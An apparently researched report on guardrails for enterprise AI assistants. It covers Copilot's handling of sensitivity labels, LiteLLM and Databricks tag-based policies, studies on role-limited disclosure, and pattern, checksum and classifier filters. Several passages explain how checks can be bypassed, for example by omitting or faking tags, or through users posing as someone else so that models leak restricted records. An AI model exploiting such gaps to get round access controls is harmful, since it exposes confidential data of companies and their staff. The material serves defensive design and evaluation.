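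Microsoft told the BBC that the error "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see". In a longer excerpt of the statement published by GMX, Microsoft said its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", but that Copilot should have excluded the protected content.

The claim about access is plausible. The user had written the affected emails, so the error gave colleagues no new way to read someone else's drafts. But the companies had written their rules to keep certain content away from Copilot even when the person asking was allowed to read it. In those two folders, the rules failed from 21 January or earlier until the fix arrived. The policies remained intact only in that their settings had not changed. A user could also paste Copilot's summary into a message without the original label.

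CPO Magazine notes that nobody outside Microsoft knows when the error began. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros called for a report on whether the faulty code had always been there or had arrived with an update, and said that checking Sent Items would have been an easy test. A sent reply often quotes the message it answers, so other people's mail may also have been involved, but it is unclear how much. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot could read entire threads in the two folders.

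### Labels only work where a program reads them

The labels on those emails and the rules were correct, but the code that fetched items from the two folders did not apply them. The gap for files on laptops had a similar cause. The files had labels and the company had a rule, but the program that had to apply the rule could not read the labels.

An assistant like Copilot reaches company data by many routes, through different applications, folders and kinds of file, and each route needs the check. Thornton and colleagues' clinic gate avoids this problem because it is the only way to reach the documents. A product becomes harder to secure as it adds features, because each new feature can open another route. The extension of the label rule to Cowork was still in development when Microsoft (2026) published a roadmap entry about it in September, so a company with a working rule for Copilot could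 not assume that it also covered Cowork.

The Project Bunny test is an easy way to find such failures. An administrator can invent a project name, put it in a labelled email or file in each place Copilot can reach, and ask Copilot about it. Bertram recommends recording Copilot's answer before switching on the rule and asking the same question afterwards. Otherwise, an answer that omits the project might only mean that Copilot never found the file. The test is worth repeating after major updates.

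For a few very sensitive files, encryption offers stronger protection. Copilot needs two usage rights, VIEW and EXTRACT, to work with an encrypted file. Bertram says a label that encrypts the file and withholds EXTRACT stops Copilot from summarising it anywhere, including in places that the DLP rule does not reach. But staff also lose the right to copy text from the file, wherever it goes.

Another label setting, BlockContentAnalysisServices, stops Copilot from working on the content in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook. It also disables text prediction and recommended labels. The content remains available to Copilot Chat and to Copilot in Teams, but an administrator who sees Copilot blocked in Word could easily assume that the file is protected everywhere.

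### Tags that select checks

A tag can also control which guardrails run. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes requests from a company's applications to the models they use. Each application sends its requests with a key that identifies it to the gateway, and keys can belong to teams.

In LiteLLM, a policy is a named group of guardrails. It does nothing until someone attaches it to all requests or to particular teams, keys, models or tags. LiteLLM's *Tag-Based Policy Attachments* works through an example in which a security team wants every healthcare application to run checks for personal and medical information:

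1. An administrator creates a policy called "high-risk-policy2" with three guardrails, for personal information, health information and a test pattern.
2. The administrator attaches the policy to the tag "health". A preview shows how many keys and teams this would affect, in this case one key and no teams.
3. The administrator creates a new key with the tag "health".
4. Someone sends a message with that key. The test guardrail detects an email address and blocks the request with an error.

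When a request goes through, the response headers list the policies that matched, the guardrails that ran and the reason for each match, here "tag:health". This makes it fairly easy to find out why a check ran.

Tags can contain wildcards. An attachment for "health-\*" matches "health-team" and "health-dev", but not "healthcare", which has no hyphen. The example in LiteLLM's *[Beta] Guardrail Policies* therefore lists both "healthcare" and "health-\*". A misspelt tag would match neither, so the key would get only the policies that apply to it for other reasons.

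Policies can also inherit guardrails from other policies. In one example, a base policy masks personal data and filters toxic language. A "strict" policy inherits both guardrails and adds a check for prompt injection, while a "relaxed" policy inherits them but removes the toxicity filter. This saves repetition, and a guardrail added to the base policy applies to every policy that inherits from it.

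The effect of removing a guardrail is harder to predict. In another of LiteLLM's examples, a baseline policy applies masking to all requests, and a policy for an internal testing team inherits from the baseline but removes masking. According to the manual, the team then runs without masking. But the manual also says that attachments are additive, so every matching attachment contributes its policy. The baseline matches the team's requests too, so by that description masking should still apply. An operator who depends on a removal should check it on LiteLLM's test page, which lists the guardrails that would run for a given team, key, model or tag.

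An administrator can also mark an attachment as a default, which applies only when no other attachment does. In LiteLLM's example, requests tagged "strict-opt-in" get a strict policy and all others get a standard one. But if the strict policy were the default, any narrower attachment that matched would switch it off, even one that only added logging.

### Who sets the tag

Authors often label their own documents, and they may forget to. LiteLLM instead reads tags from the stored record of the key or team, so an application can't drop its "health" tag by leaving it out of a request. The application could still use a different key that lacks the tag, so whoever controls key creation also controls which checks run.

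Databricks lets the caller set tags directly. The application adds a header to its request, such as one giving the project as "p-1042", and the operator's policy can read it. The policy is a short function in SQL or Python that returns ALLOW, DENY or ASK. It runs before the model is called and again on the model's answer, with the same tags each time. Databricks' *Service policy function reference* warns that a tag alone does not establish the caller's identity or permission to use a project.

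If a caller leaves the tag out, the policy receives an empty set of tags, and the result depends on how the function handles the missing tag. In SQL, comparing a missing tag with a value raises an error, which Databricks treats as a denial. In Python, Databricks recommends reading optional fields with get(), which returns an empty value when the field is missing and raises no error. Suppose a policy denies requests tagged "restricted" and allows everything else. A request without the tag is denied if the function compares the tag directly in SQL, but allowed if it uses get() in Python, because an empty value is not "restricted".

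A caller can also supply a false tag. If a policy allows requests tagged with project p-1042, anyone who can reach the service can enter that number, and the missing-tag rule won't catch the request because the tag is present. Databricks advises checking permissions against trusted identity data. Its policies receive the identity the request runs under separately from the tags, so a function can check whether that identity belongs to the project.

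When a policy requires the user to approve a tool call, the prompt doesn't show the call's tags, and Databricks can reuse the approval for a call that matches except for its tags. An approval for one project could therefore cover the same action in another. Databricks recommends using only ALLOW and DENY in policies that depend on tags.

Caller-supplied tags are useful for sorting requests and for adding checks that the caller wants. They are a poor basis for compulsory checks, because a caller can avoid a check by omitting the tag that triggers it or claiming a tag that removes it. It is safer to run compulsory checks on every request and relax them only for callers whose identity the system has verified.

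The table shows the effects of several tags. The Databricks rows assume a SQL policy that allows requests with the project tag "p-1042" and denies all others.

| Tag | Who sets it | Policy | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Highly Confidential" on a board memo | Author | Purview rule naming that label | Copilot leaves out the text but may cite the memo |
| No label on the same memo | Nobody | No rule matches | Copilot can use the text |
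| "health" on a LiteLLM key | Creator of the key | "high-risk-policy2" | Three guardrails run; an email address triggers a block |
| No tag on a LiteLLM key | Nobody | Only policies attached in other ways | Health checks may not run |
| Project "p-1042" in a Databricks header | Caller | Project policy | Allow |
| No project in the header | Nobody | Project policy | Deny, because the comparison fails |
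| "p-1042" from someone outside the project | Caller, falsely | Project policy | Allow, wrongly, because the policy doesn't check identity |

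## Limiting answers to permitted roles and subjects

If a user isn't allowed to see any of a document, the system can keep it from the model. Often, though, the user is allowed to see part of it, such as the office address in a personnel file but not the performance review, so the limit has to apply to the answer. The same is true of information the model may have learned in training, which restricting access to the company's files can't withhold. A role limit depends on who is asking, so a manager may be allowed to learn a salary that a colleague is not. A subject limit depends on the topic and usually applies to everyone, as when a company stops its human resources assistant from discussing elections.

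### Telling the model the rules

The simplest role limit is an instruction in the prompt. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) tested this with an invented company of 45,233 employees. For each question, the model received two rules, the record of the employee concerned and the records of five others. The rules let users see all of their own data, but another person's data only if they work in human resources or supervise that person. The model had to reply with the requested value or a fixed refusal, so a program could grade nearly all the answers by comparing text.

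Seven models were given three sets of 3,500 questions. In some questions, the user pretended to be someone else and imitated the format of the operator's instructions. The table gives the share of correct responses.

| Model | Permitted requests | Forbidden requests | False identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 96% | 65% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 35% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 24% | 45% |
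| R1-Qwen 32B | 95% | 35% | 14% |
| Phi-4 14B | 84% | 35% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 10% | 4% |

Llama 3.3 did best on permitted requests because it answered almost everyone. GPT-4o mini failed mostly by garbling its replies or making up data, whereas the other models mainly leaked restricted information. GPT-4o responded correctly only 59% of the time when users asked as the employee's supervisor, a role that entitled them to an answer.

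These models are old, and current ones would probably do better. But the task was also easy, with two short rules and tidy data. Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary database controls could protect a table like this one. They chose it because a model that fails on it is likely to do worse with real documents.

### Checking the request separately

A second model call can check the first. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested this on assistants that turn questions into SQL, the language used to query databases. They added four roles to two public collections of databases, Spider and BIRD. The top role could read everything, while the others could read only some tables or columns. A program worked out which questions the assistant was allowed to answer for each role.

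The researchers compared three designs:

- Prompting. One model reads the question and the role's permissions, then writes a query or refuses.
- Verification. One model writes the query without seeing the permissions. A second call compares the query with the permissions and allows or denies it.
- Fine-tuning. The researchers train a model further on examples of permitted queries and correct refusals.

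The table shows F1 scores for refusals when the prompt contained no worked examples. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and each refusal counts as a block.

| Model and design | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, prompting | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini, verification | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, prompting | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B, verification | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuning | 0.93 | 0.66 |

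Verification helped both models, but Mistral's gain came mostly from using GPT-4o mini as its checker. When Mistral checked its own queries on Spider, it caught 96% of forbidden requests, but only about half of its refusals were right. It scored 0.66, while a system that refused everything would score 0.67 if half the requests were forbidden.

GPT-4o mini did worse with verification than with prompting on both Spider and BIRD when the prompts included worked examples. Fine-tuning gave the best score on Spider, but the fine-tuned model was trained only on Spider databases and did much worse on BIRD.

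Every design performed worse with long policies. On BIRD, the F1 of GPT-4o mini with verification fell from 0.90 with short policies (about 2,700 characters) to 0.69 with long ones (about 22,700). Its recall rose slightly, from 95% to 97%, but its precision fell from 86% to 53%, which means it refused many legitimate requests. The paper also reports that 33% of forbidden requests got through under long policies. That figure and the 97% recall cannot both be right, since a recall of 97% means only 3% got through.

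Some smaller models wrote "Access Denied" and then the forbidden query. A program that discards everything after the refusal would prevent this. A program could even do the whole check here, because an SQL query names the tables and columns it uses. Klisura and colleagues used models instead to find out whether they could reason about permissions.

### Filtering the question and the answer

Ordinary prose has no list of tables and columns for a filter to check, so the filter has to judge its meaning. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) puts one filter before the model and another after it. The input filter is a language model that reads plain descriptions of all the roles and picks out those that might ask the question. It lets the question through only if the user's role is among them. The output filter judges the draft answer in a similar way. Between the two, the search favours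 documents suited to the user's role, and a separate model blocks drafts that the documents don't support.

The researchers tested the system on 603 spell descriptions from the game Dungeons & Dragons, with character classes in place of job roles. A wizard, for example, could ask about Fireball but not about Cure Wounds. Public models have already learned about the game in training, so the researchers could check whether a model's answers included information that the search had withheld. They wrote 389 questions, and the system was supposed to block 261 of them.

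The best version of ARBITER, built on the open model Qwen2.5-14B, made the right decision 85% of the time. A fixed rule that matched the user's class against each spell's tags was right 91% of the time, and blocking every question would have been right 67% of the time. The published precision and recall imply that ARBITER let through about 24 of the 261 forbidden questions and the fixed rule about 5. They wrongly blocked similar numbers of permitted questions, about 35 and 32. ARBITER is more flexible than the fixed rule, but it made more errors, and most of the additional errors were forbidden questions it let through.

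The fixed rule also let restricted information through because the model answered from memory. In one example, a paladin asked about Conjure Animals, and the model described the spell without the document. This should be less of a problem for a company's own secrets, which are unlikely to be in a public model's training data.

Each filter caught some forbidden questions that the other missed. With Qwen, the input filter alone caught 60% of forbidden questions, the output filter alone 87% and both together 91%. With DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 85%, 44% and 90%. An operator that can run only one filter would need to test both on its own model. The researchers did not measure the delay that the filters add.

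### Answering at different levels of detail

These systems either answer or refuse, but sometimes the user should get part of the answer. Klisura and colleagues also ran tests on a set of workplace requests, some of which called for partial access. On the easiest requests, GPT-4o mini's F1 score for partial access was 0.03 with prompting and 0.12 with verification.

Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Candour*, train models to adjust the level of detail to the user's role, an approach they call graduated disclosure. In one example, a user asks whether a patient has any test results. The model tells administrative staff that the patient has had several tests, but gives no results. It tells support staff what some of the tests were for, including a possible brain tumour. Doctors and nurses get the measurements and the diagnosis.

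The example also shows how hard it is to separate permitted information from forbidden information. The policy did not allow support staff to receive diagnostic information, yet they can learn a great deal from the phrase "a possible brain tumour".

The researchers used two sets of records. The first contains 100 invented company records, each written as continuous text with eight layers of information, from a public title to board decisions. Interns may receive the first layer, analysts the first three, managers the first six and executives all eight. The second contains 2,114 clinical notes with six layers and three roles. The model always reads the whole record.

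Training uses reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers to each question, a model judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines a small reward for keeping the model's reasoning separate from its answer, a reward for the right level of detail, and a penalty for leaks.

For the reward, the judge estimates how much of the answer is of low, medium or high sensitivity. The central term is

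2.0 × M_auth − 1.2 × M_unauth,

where M_auth is the share of the content that the role may receive and M_unauth is the rest. Other terms steer each role towards a typical answer. In the company records, an intern's answer should contain about one figure and an executive's about 18.

The reward alone would miss an answer that has the right overall level but gives away one secret number. For the penalty, the judge therefore gets a list of facts that the role may not learn and looks for each of them in the answer. Apart from a small surcharge for personal data, each leaked fact costs

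3 × (0.85c + 0.15m).

Here c is the judge's confidence, from 0 to 1, and m is 1 for an exact leak, 0.9 for a paraphrase and 0.6 for an approximation. When c is 1, the penalty is 3.00 for an exact leak and 2.82 for an approximate one, so rounding a secret figure reduces the penalty only slightly. The three worst leaks count in full, and any others count at 70%.

The main measure is appropriate disclosure, the share of answers that are correct and leak nothing. Three small open models scored 53–90% after this training. They scored 7–51% with the simpler methods: prompting, a classifier that decided whether to answer, and fine-tuning on example answers with or without the policy in the prompt. The table compares some of these results with two uses of GPT-5.1, a much stronger model.

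| System | Company records | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompting | 49% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained | 90% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 82% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B, trained | 78% | 68% |
| GPT-5.1, prompting | 79% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, answers filtered by GPT-5.1 | 83% | Not reported |

Training reduced Qwen's leaks on company records from 47% of answers to 6%. But GPT-5.1, given only a prompt, did better on clinical notes than two of the three trained models. The gap between 53–90% and 7–51% is therefore partly due to how weak the untrained small models were. The two large models the paper tested with a prompt, GPT-5.1 and Mistral Large 3, date from the end of 2025.

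GPT-4.1 Nano was the judge in training and in the final tests, so the models could have learned to write answers that this judge in particular scores highly. This does not seem to have happened much, since a judge from another company, Mistral, gave the trained Qwen 89% on company records. Human reviewers also agreed with GPT-4.1 Nano on 29 of 30 leak decisions.

A bigger drawback is that training fixes the policy, so an operator could not simply edit a rule when a project became confidential. Training Qwen took 24–30 hours on one graphics processor. Each role in the tests could also see everything that the role below it could see. In real companies, finance and personnel staff each see things that the other may not.

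### Limiting the subject

An operator can limit subjects by listing denied topics, but any subject that nobody thought to ban gets through. Listing permitted topics instead closes that gap but also blocks harmless questions that nobody foresaw.

Companies have often written down the limits already, in the design documents for the assistant. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, describe a way to turn these documents into guardrails:

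1. A language model finds the sentences that set limits and sorts them into permitted inputs, forbidden inputs, permitted outputs and forbidden outputs. Another model checks the result.
2. The system attaches examples from the same documents to each rule, without inventing new ones. The result is called a policy tree.
3. The system turns the tree into prompts for two model judges, one for inputs and one for outputs. A security engineer approves, edits or rejects the prompts.
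4. When the assistant is running, the judges classify each text as inside or outside the limits and give a one-sentence reason. The system then allows the text, blocks it or raises an alert.

One of the two test cases was a human resources agent at a real company. Its documents limited it to resolved cases from the personnel department's portal, so those cases became a permitted input and sales and IT records were excluded. The documents also called for flagging help articles that contained employee identifiers, so such articles became a forbidden output. The input judge should allow "Update my address on Workday" but block a message that contains a home address. It should also block a request to repair the office coffee machine, which is harmless but unrelated to personnel.

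The models missed many of the rules that security engineers had listed. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53% of the rules for the human resources agent and 19% of those for a security agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 4% and 3%. Kholkar and Ahuja report that engineers deployed both sets of prompts after minimal changes, which is surprising if the extraction had missed so many rules.

Enforcement was better but still weak. GPT-4o judged 73% of 100 inputs and 71% of 100 outputs correctly for the human resources agent. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, got 40% and 32% right, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The paper calls GPT-4o's accuracy highly effective for a first line of defence. That is hard to accept without knowing how many of the errors were false positives, which would frustrate users, and how many were false negatives, which would let prohibited content through.

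### Should a model apply the limits?

Thornton and colleagues argue that a model should not decide who may see which information. A privacy law can require a clinic to restrict its records without saying which nurse may see which patient, so an accountable person has to make that choice. They add that a stronger model would still decide by probability, and its decisions could change with the wording of the request.

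Fazlija et al. and Srivastav et al. reply that one document can contain both public and confidential information. If a file contains public job descriptions and private performance reports, a gate that works on whole documents must either withhold both or release both. Splitting the file doesn't fully solve the problem, because a single paragraph can mention both public revenue growth and a secret acquisition. Srivastav et al. add that a model needs access to the exact revenue to tell an intern only that the company was "profitable".

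The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. In the fictional clinic, models had to decide who should have access, and they did badly. In graduated disclosure, people decide that in advance and the model only applies their decision. This is a more reasonable task for a model, but models still make mistakes at it. Even the trained Qwen leaked something in 6% of its answers about company records, and a gate with correct labels would have withheld those facts.

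The case against gates rests on examples more than measurements. Srivastav and colleagues built company records that each mixed all eight layers, and they didn't include filtering at the search stage in their comparison. Their results therefore don't show how often real documents are mixed or how much a gate would withhold. Lorenzo and colleagues did compare their filters with a fixed rule, and the rule performed better, but each spell was a separate document with its own tags, which suits a rule. None of these researchers tested having a person approve a harmless summary of a secret record and label the summary separately.

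Neither approach can stop people from working things out from what they are allowed to know. Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, prove a lower limit on this kind of leak. Suppose someone guesses a secret value from G options and is right with probability p. Their advantage over blind guessing is

(p − 1/G) / (1 − 1/G),

which is 0 for a blind guess and 1 for certainty. If job titles let a colleague pick the right one of four salary bands 70% of the time, the advantage is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.6, even if the assistant never mentions a salary. To reduce it, the company would have to restrict job titles too.

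An operator can use a gate to remove whatever a role must never receive and let the model adjust the detail of the rest. Fazlija and colleagues recommend using a model's own limits on its answers alongside ordinary access controls. Srivastav and colleagues suggest also scanning the model's output with fixed rules, though they have not tested this and warn that it might block some of the harmless summaries the model has learned to write.

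## How deterministic filters work

To scan answers with fixed rules, an operator has to describe the forbidden text in advance, precisely enough for a program to find it. A filter can find a project's code name by checking a list. To find a card number, it checks the format and calculates a checksum. To identify a plain run of digits, it often has to check the nearby words as well.

### Word lists and patterns

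Databricks' *Custom guardrail examples* includes a rule that blocks requests mentioning secret projects. The rule converts each message to lower case and searches it for three code names, including "projectfalcon". It blocks a message about "ProjectFalcon" but lets "Project Falcon" through because of the space. The operator would have to list both spellings to block both.

A substring filter looks for a string of characters anywhere in the text, even inside a longer word. This helps with plurals, since "lawsuit" also matches "lawsuits", but it causes false matches. If the filter ignores case, "DNI", the abbreviation for Argentina's national identity number, matches "midnight". A filter that matches only whole words avoids this mistake, but its list must also include plurals.

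A regular expression describes a pattern instead of a fixed string. Databricks gives `\bEMP-\d{6}\b` as a pattern for employee numbers. `\b` marks the edge of a word, `EMP-` matches those exact characters and `\d{6}` matches six digits in a row. The pattern matches "EMP-004217" but not "EMP-4217" or "employee 004217".

### The Luhn checksum

Plenty of 16-digit numbers are not card numbers, and a pattern alone cannot always separate them. Card numbers have a built-in test, because the last digit depends on all the others. Hans Peter Luhn of IBM devised the calculation in 1954 to help catch typing errors:

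1. Double every second digit, starting with the second from the right.
2. If a doubled digit is greater than 9, subtract 9 from it.
3. Add up all the digits, including the ones that did not change. The number is valid if the sum is a multiple of 10.

Programmers use 4111 1111 1111 1111 as a test number. The doubled digits are the 4 and seven of the 1s, which become 8 and seven 2s and add up to 22. The other eight digits are all 1s and add 8. The sum is 30, a multiple of 10, so the number passes. If the last digit were 2, the sum would be 31 and the number would fail.

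For any first 15 digits, exactly one final digit makes the checksum a multiple of 10, so one in ten random 16-digit strings passes. A filter that didn't also check how the number starts would mistake about a tenth of a shop's random 16-digit order numbers for card numbers. Microsoft's *Common usage scenarios for sensitive information types* describes an invented bank that accepts only numbers beginning with its own prefixes, 411111 and 433512. A random 16-digit string has about two chances in ten million of having one of those prefixes and passing the checksum, but the rule ignores every other bank's cards.

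The checksum detects any single wrong digit, so if a model miscopies one digit of a real card number, the number fails the test and the filter lets it through to the user with 15 of the 16 digits correct.

Other identifiers have their own checksums. India's Aadhaar identity number uses the Verhoeff algorithm, which also catches every swap of two neighbouring digits, including the swap of 09 and 90 that Luhn misses. An Aadhaar number has only one check digit, so one random string in ten passes. International bank account numbers have two check digits, which cuts this to about one in a hundred. US Social Security numbers have no checksum.

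### Context words

For a number without a checksum, a filter can look for a related word nearby, such as "SSN" next to nine digits. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* explains that each Purview rule has a primary element, usually a pattern, and may have supporting elements, which must appear within a set number of characters of the primary one. In one example, a nine-digit number counts as a match only if an account number, a name or a date of birth appears within 250 characters. A name that starts inside this window but ends outside it doesn't count.

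A match's confidence level depends on the amount of supporting evidence. According to Microsoft's *Credit card number*, a number with the right pattern and a valid checksum gets low confidence by itself, but high confidence if a card-related word or an expiry date appears within 300 characters. An operator who acts only on high-confidence matches gets fewer false positives but misses more cards.

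Microsoft suggests requiring high confidence when a policy acts on a handful of matches, and accepting low confidence when it needs 20 or more. This makes sense because a file with 20 card-like numbers is probably a list of cards, even if it contains no words that identify them. But a sheet of 200 random order numbers would also contain about 20 that pass the checksum, although fewer would also start with digits that card numbers use.

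### Format and schema checks

Some rules check the form of a whole message. The simplest is a length limit, and one of Databricks' examples rejects prompts of more than 8,000 characters. A schema is stricter because it lists the fields that a structured answer must contain and the type of value each may hold. A program can then reject an answer that lacks a field or has text where a number belongs.

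Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to list the personal data in 560 messy texts as JSON, a standard format for structured data. A format check would catch the 14 outputs that were not valid JSON. The model also labelled nearly half of the card numbers as Social Security numbers. A format check would accept those answers because the wrong label was still a permitted one.

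Rules can also check the instructions a model sends to a tool. One Databricks example blocks any tool call whose "repo" field, which names a code repository, is exactly "prod-infra". If another tool called this field "repository", the rule would find no "repo" field and allow the call. A second example lets an agent upload files only to repositories that match an approved list.

### A measured example

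Databricks sells a filter made of such rules, Sensitive Data Detection, which is in beta. Databricks' *Detect sensitive data with a service policy* lists its 15 categories and the checks behind each:

| Checks | Categories |
|---|---|
| Pattern | Email address, IP address, MAC address (a device's network identifier), UK National Insurance number, Indian tax number |
| Pattern and checksum | Payment card, international bank account |
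| Pattern and context word | Phone number; US Social Security, taxpayer, passport and bank account numbers |
| Pattern, checksum and context word | Vehicle identification number, UK health service number, Indian Aadhaar number |

The operator chooses whether a match masks the value or blocks the whole message. Masking requires only the right format, plus a valid checksum if the category has one. Blocking requires more evidence when the value is all digits. For example, masking could replace a nine-digit part number with the placeholder [US_SSN], but blocking would ignore the number unless a word such as "SSN" appeared nearby. Databricks reasons that an unnecessary mask does less harm than a missed value, whereas an unnecessary block stops the user's work.

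Databricks reports that on public benchmarks, blocking had a precision of 0.99 and masking had a recall of 0.96. For each setting, this is the measure on which it should do well. Databricks doesn't report recall for blocking, which would show how many Social Security numbers pass because no context word is near them, or precision for masking, which would show how many part numbers the filter masks by mistake. The filter adds less than 50 milliseconds per turn.

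The test data came from the public dataset AI4Privacy pii-masking-200k; Faker, a program that makes up names, addresses and numbers; and values that Databricks built from the published specification of each identifier. *PIIBench* (2026) describes the AI4Privacy datasets as synthetic, and *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) says that their use of templates limits variety. Values built from a specification are always correctly formatted, so they don't test whether the filter catches identifiers that people write differently. Databricks says recall was at or near 1.0 for most categories and lower for a few, such as US passports, where the test data had many formats. It attributes the lower recall to the data rather than the detector, but users also write numbers in many formats.

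Precision would also be lower if identifiers were rarer in live answers than in the benchmarks. For example, if half of the benchmark texts contained identifiers but only one in a hundred live answers did, precision would fall from 0.99 to about 0.50 with the same error rates.

### The same rules on messier text

Zafar and Nowaczyk measured how much messy writing affects Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that finds most identifiers with patterns and finds names with a learned model. They compared 100 tidy texts with the 560 messy ones, which had typos, shorthand, missing punctuation or mixed English and Spanish. The table shows Presidio's recall for identifiers with a recognisable format.

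| Identifier | Tidy text | Messy text |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security number | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IP address | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Date of birth | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Email address | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Phone number | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Card number | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The rules still worked well for identifiers that people nearly always write in the same way. Odd spacing caused errors with card numbers, as did extensions such as "x84895" with phone numbers. Recall for dates of birth was perfect, but Presidio also tagged plain numbers such as "6574" as dates, and its precision for dates of birth on the messy texts was only 0.49.

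Presidio is a different product, so these figures don't show how well Databricks' filter would perform. The messy texts also came from templates filled in by Faker, and real texts may be messier. Zafar and Nowaczyk scored leniently too, counting a detection as correct if it overlapped with the right text, so a mask that left half a card number visible would have counted as a success.

### Names and other free text

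Sensitive Data Detection does not look for names, places or organisations, because they have no format to match. "Rose" and "Will" are also ordinary words, and even a perfect list of names would not show which ones to hide. Databricks suggests adding a model judge for this. Under its sample prompt, the judge should flag a message addressed to "Kattie" but not a mention of the investor Warren Buffett in a business context. That distinction depends on who the person is and why the text mentions them.

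The filter also leaves out identifiers that are just a run of digits with no checksum or standard format, such as some national identity numbers, because a rule for these would match too much ordinary text.

A company that has a list of the values it wants to protect can search for them directly. Microsoft calls this exact data match, and the company using it supplies the values in a database that it can refresh. This works well for customer account numbers. It would be less reliable for names, since both words in a name like Will Rose may also appear in a sentence about flowers.

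Vats and colleagues tested Presidio on a much wider range of personal data, covering 51 types in 25 languages. On a sample of 1,000 synthetic records, it found 23% of the low-sensitivity items, such as cities and job titles, but only 7% of the high-sensitivity ones, which include health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 74% and 77% of the high-sensitivity items. Presidio found just 2% of partial mentions, such as the last four digits of a Social Security number.

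Much of this gap probably comes from missing rules more than from bad ones, since Presidio found almost nothing in many of the 51 types. The sensitivity levels are also uncertain, because human annotators agreed on them only modestly (Cohen's kappa of 0.25). Still, an operator would be badly mistaken to assume that a pattern filter covers "personal data" in general.

### Tracing and testing a verdict

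Every decision a deterministic filter makes comes from a rule that an engineer can find and edit, and some products help locate that rule. Databricks' block notice lists the matched categories, such as "US_SSN, CREDIT_CARD". Microsoft's *Customizing Presidio Analyzer* shows how to print an explanation for each match.

A rule is a short piece of text, so a company can keep every version and rerun last month's rule on last month's answer. It can also test a new version on saved examples before using it. Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend collecting the cases that a filter misses, turning them into new patterns, then testing on both the old cases and the new ones. The old cases matter because a pattern loose enough to catch one more format may also start catching harmless numbers.

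### Upkeep

Someone has to do this work continually. Microsoft's guide to common scenarios resembles a list of customer complaints. The last column of this table gives a likely side effect of each fix.

| Problem | Microsoft's fix | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|
| The card rule misses 4111/1111/1111/1111 because of the slashes | Add a pattern with slashes and keep the Luhn check | Few, but other unusual separators still get through |
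| A company's test numbers look like Social Security numbers | Exclude those numbers | A real number identical to a test number gets through |
| Phone numbers in email signatures look like Australian company numbers | Ignore matches near words such as "Phone" | A real company number in a signature gets through |
| "Confidential" appears in a standard email disclaimer | Ignore the word when it stands between two set phrases | The matches return when someone rewrites the disclaimer |
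| In a large spreadsheet, the context word is more than 300 characters from a US bank routing number | Accept the word anywhere in the document | One mention can support many unrelated numbers |

Customers can't edit Microsoft's built-in rules, so several of these fixes start with a copy, which the customer then has to maintain.

Filtering in several languages takes more work. Microsoft advises customers to enter a phrase that mixes Chinese and English twice, with and without a space between the two languages, and to keep English-only phrases in a separate list. Identifiers also differ between countries. Apart from its international categories, Sensitive Data Detection covers only the United States, the United Kingdom and India, so a company in France would have to write its own rule for French social security numbers.

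### Why word lists struggle with toxicity

Toxic language has no format or checksum, so a deterministic filter can only match words and phrases. *EGS* (Fei, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a guardrail for school chatbots, gives an example of a harmless question: "What are the legal consequences for teenagers who commit crimes?" A list that included "commit crimes" would block it. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) quotes a sentence that human raters judged toxic, "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools". It contains no slur or swear word, so an ordinary word list would let it through.

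Adding "disabled" to the list would catch the second sentence, but it would also block a parent asking about wheelchair access. Lists that contain words for groups of people can silence those groups. People can also reword a text to avoid a list.

Fei and colleagues started with about 20,000 harmful terms and looked for the ones that were safe to block on sight. They scored each term by comparing how often it occurred in harmful and harmless texts. If a term appears in u of U harmful texts and s of V harmless ones, its score is

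[(u + 1) / (U − u + 1)] / [(s + 1) / (V − s + 1)].

The added 1s prevent a division by zero when a term never appears in harmless text. A term found in 30 of 1,000 harmful texts and 2 of 1,000 harmless ones scores about 10.6. But if only 1 in 100 questions were harmful, about 87% of the questions containing that term would still be harmless.

The researchers tried several cut-offs and got the best results from the top 5%, or roughly 1,000 terms. "Commit crimes", "hate speech" and "having sex" could score highly, although students use them in ordinary questions about law, civics and health. After experts reviewed the list and the researchers saw it in real use, 350 terms remained for immediate blocking, less than 2% of the original list. The guardrail applies the other terms only after a learned classifier has assessed the context.

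## How learned classifiers and model judges work

Learned classifiers and model judges can take into account the text around a phrase, which a word list would need in order to distinguish a civics question containing "commit crimes" from a threat. Guard models such as Llama Guard are trained for the task, like other learned classifiers, but also receive a list of harms in the prompt, like model judges.

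### A small classifier

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, describes LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters. Its base is an encoder, a model that converts text into numbers instead of writing new text. LeanGuard needs a single pass:

1. The encoder processes the question and the answer together and condenses them into one list of numbers.
2. Three small layers multiply that list by learned weights. One layer covers whether the request is harmful, one whether the assistant refused and one whether the answer is harmful.
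3. Each layer produces a probability, for example 0.83 that the answer is harmful.

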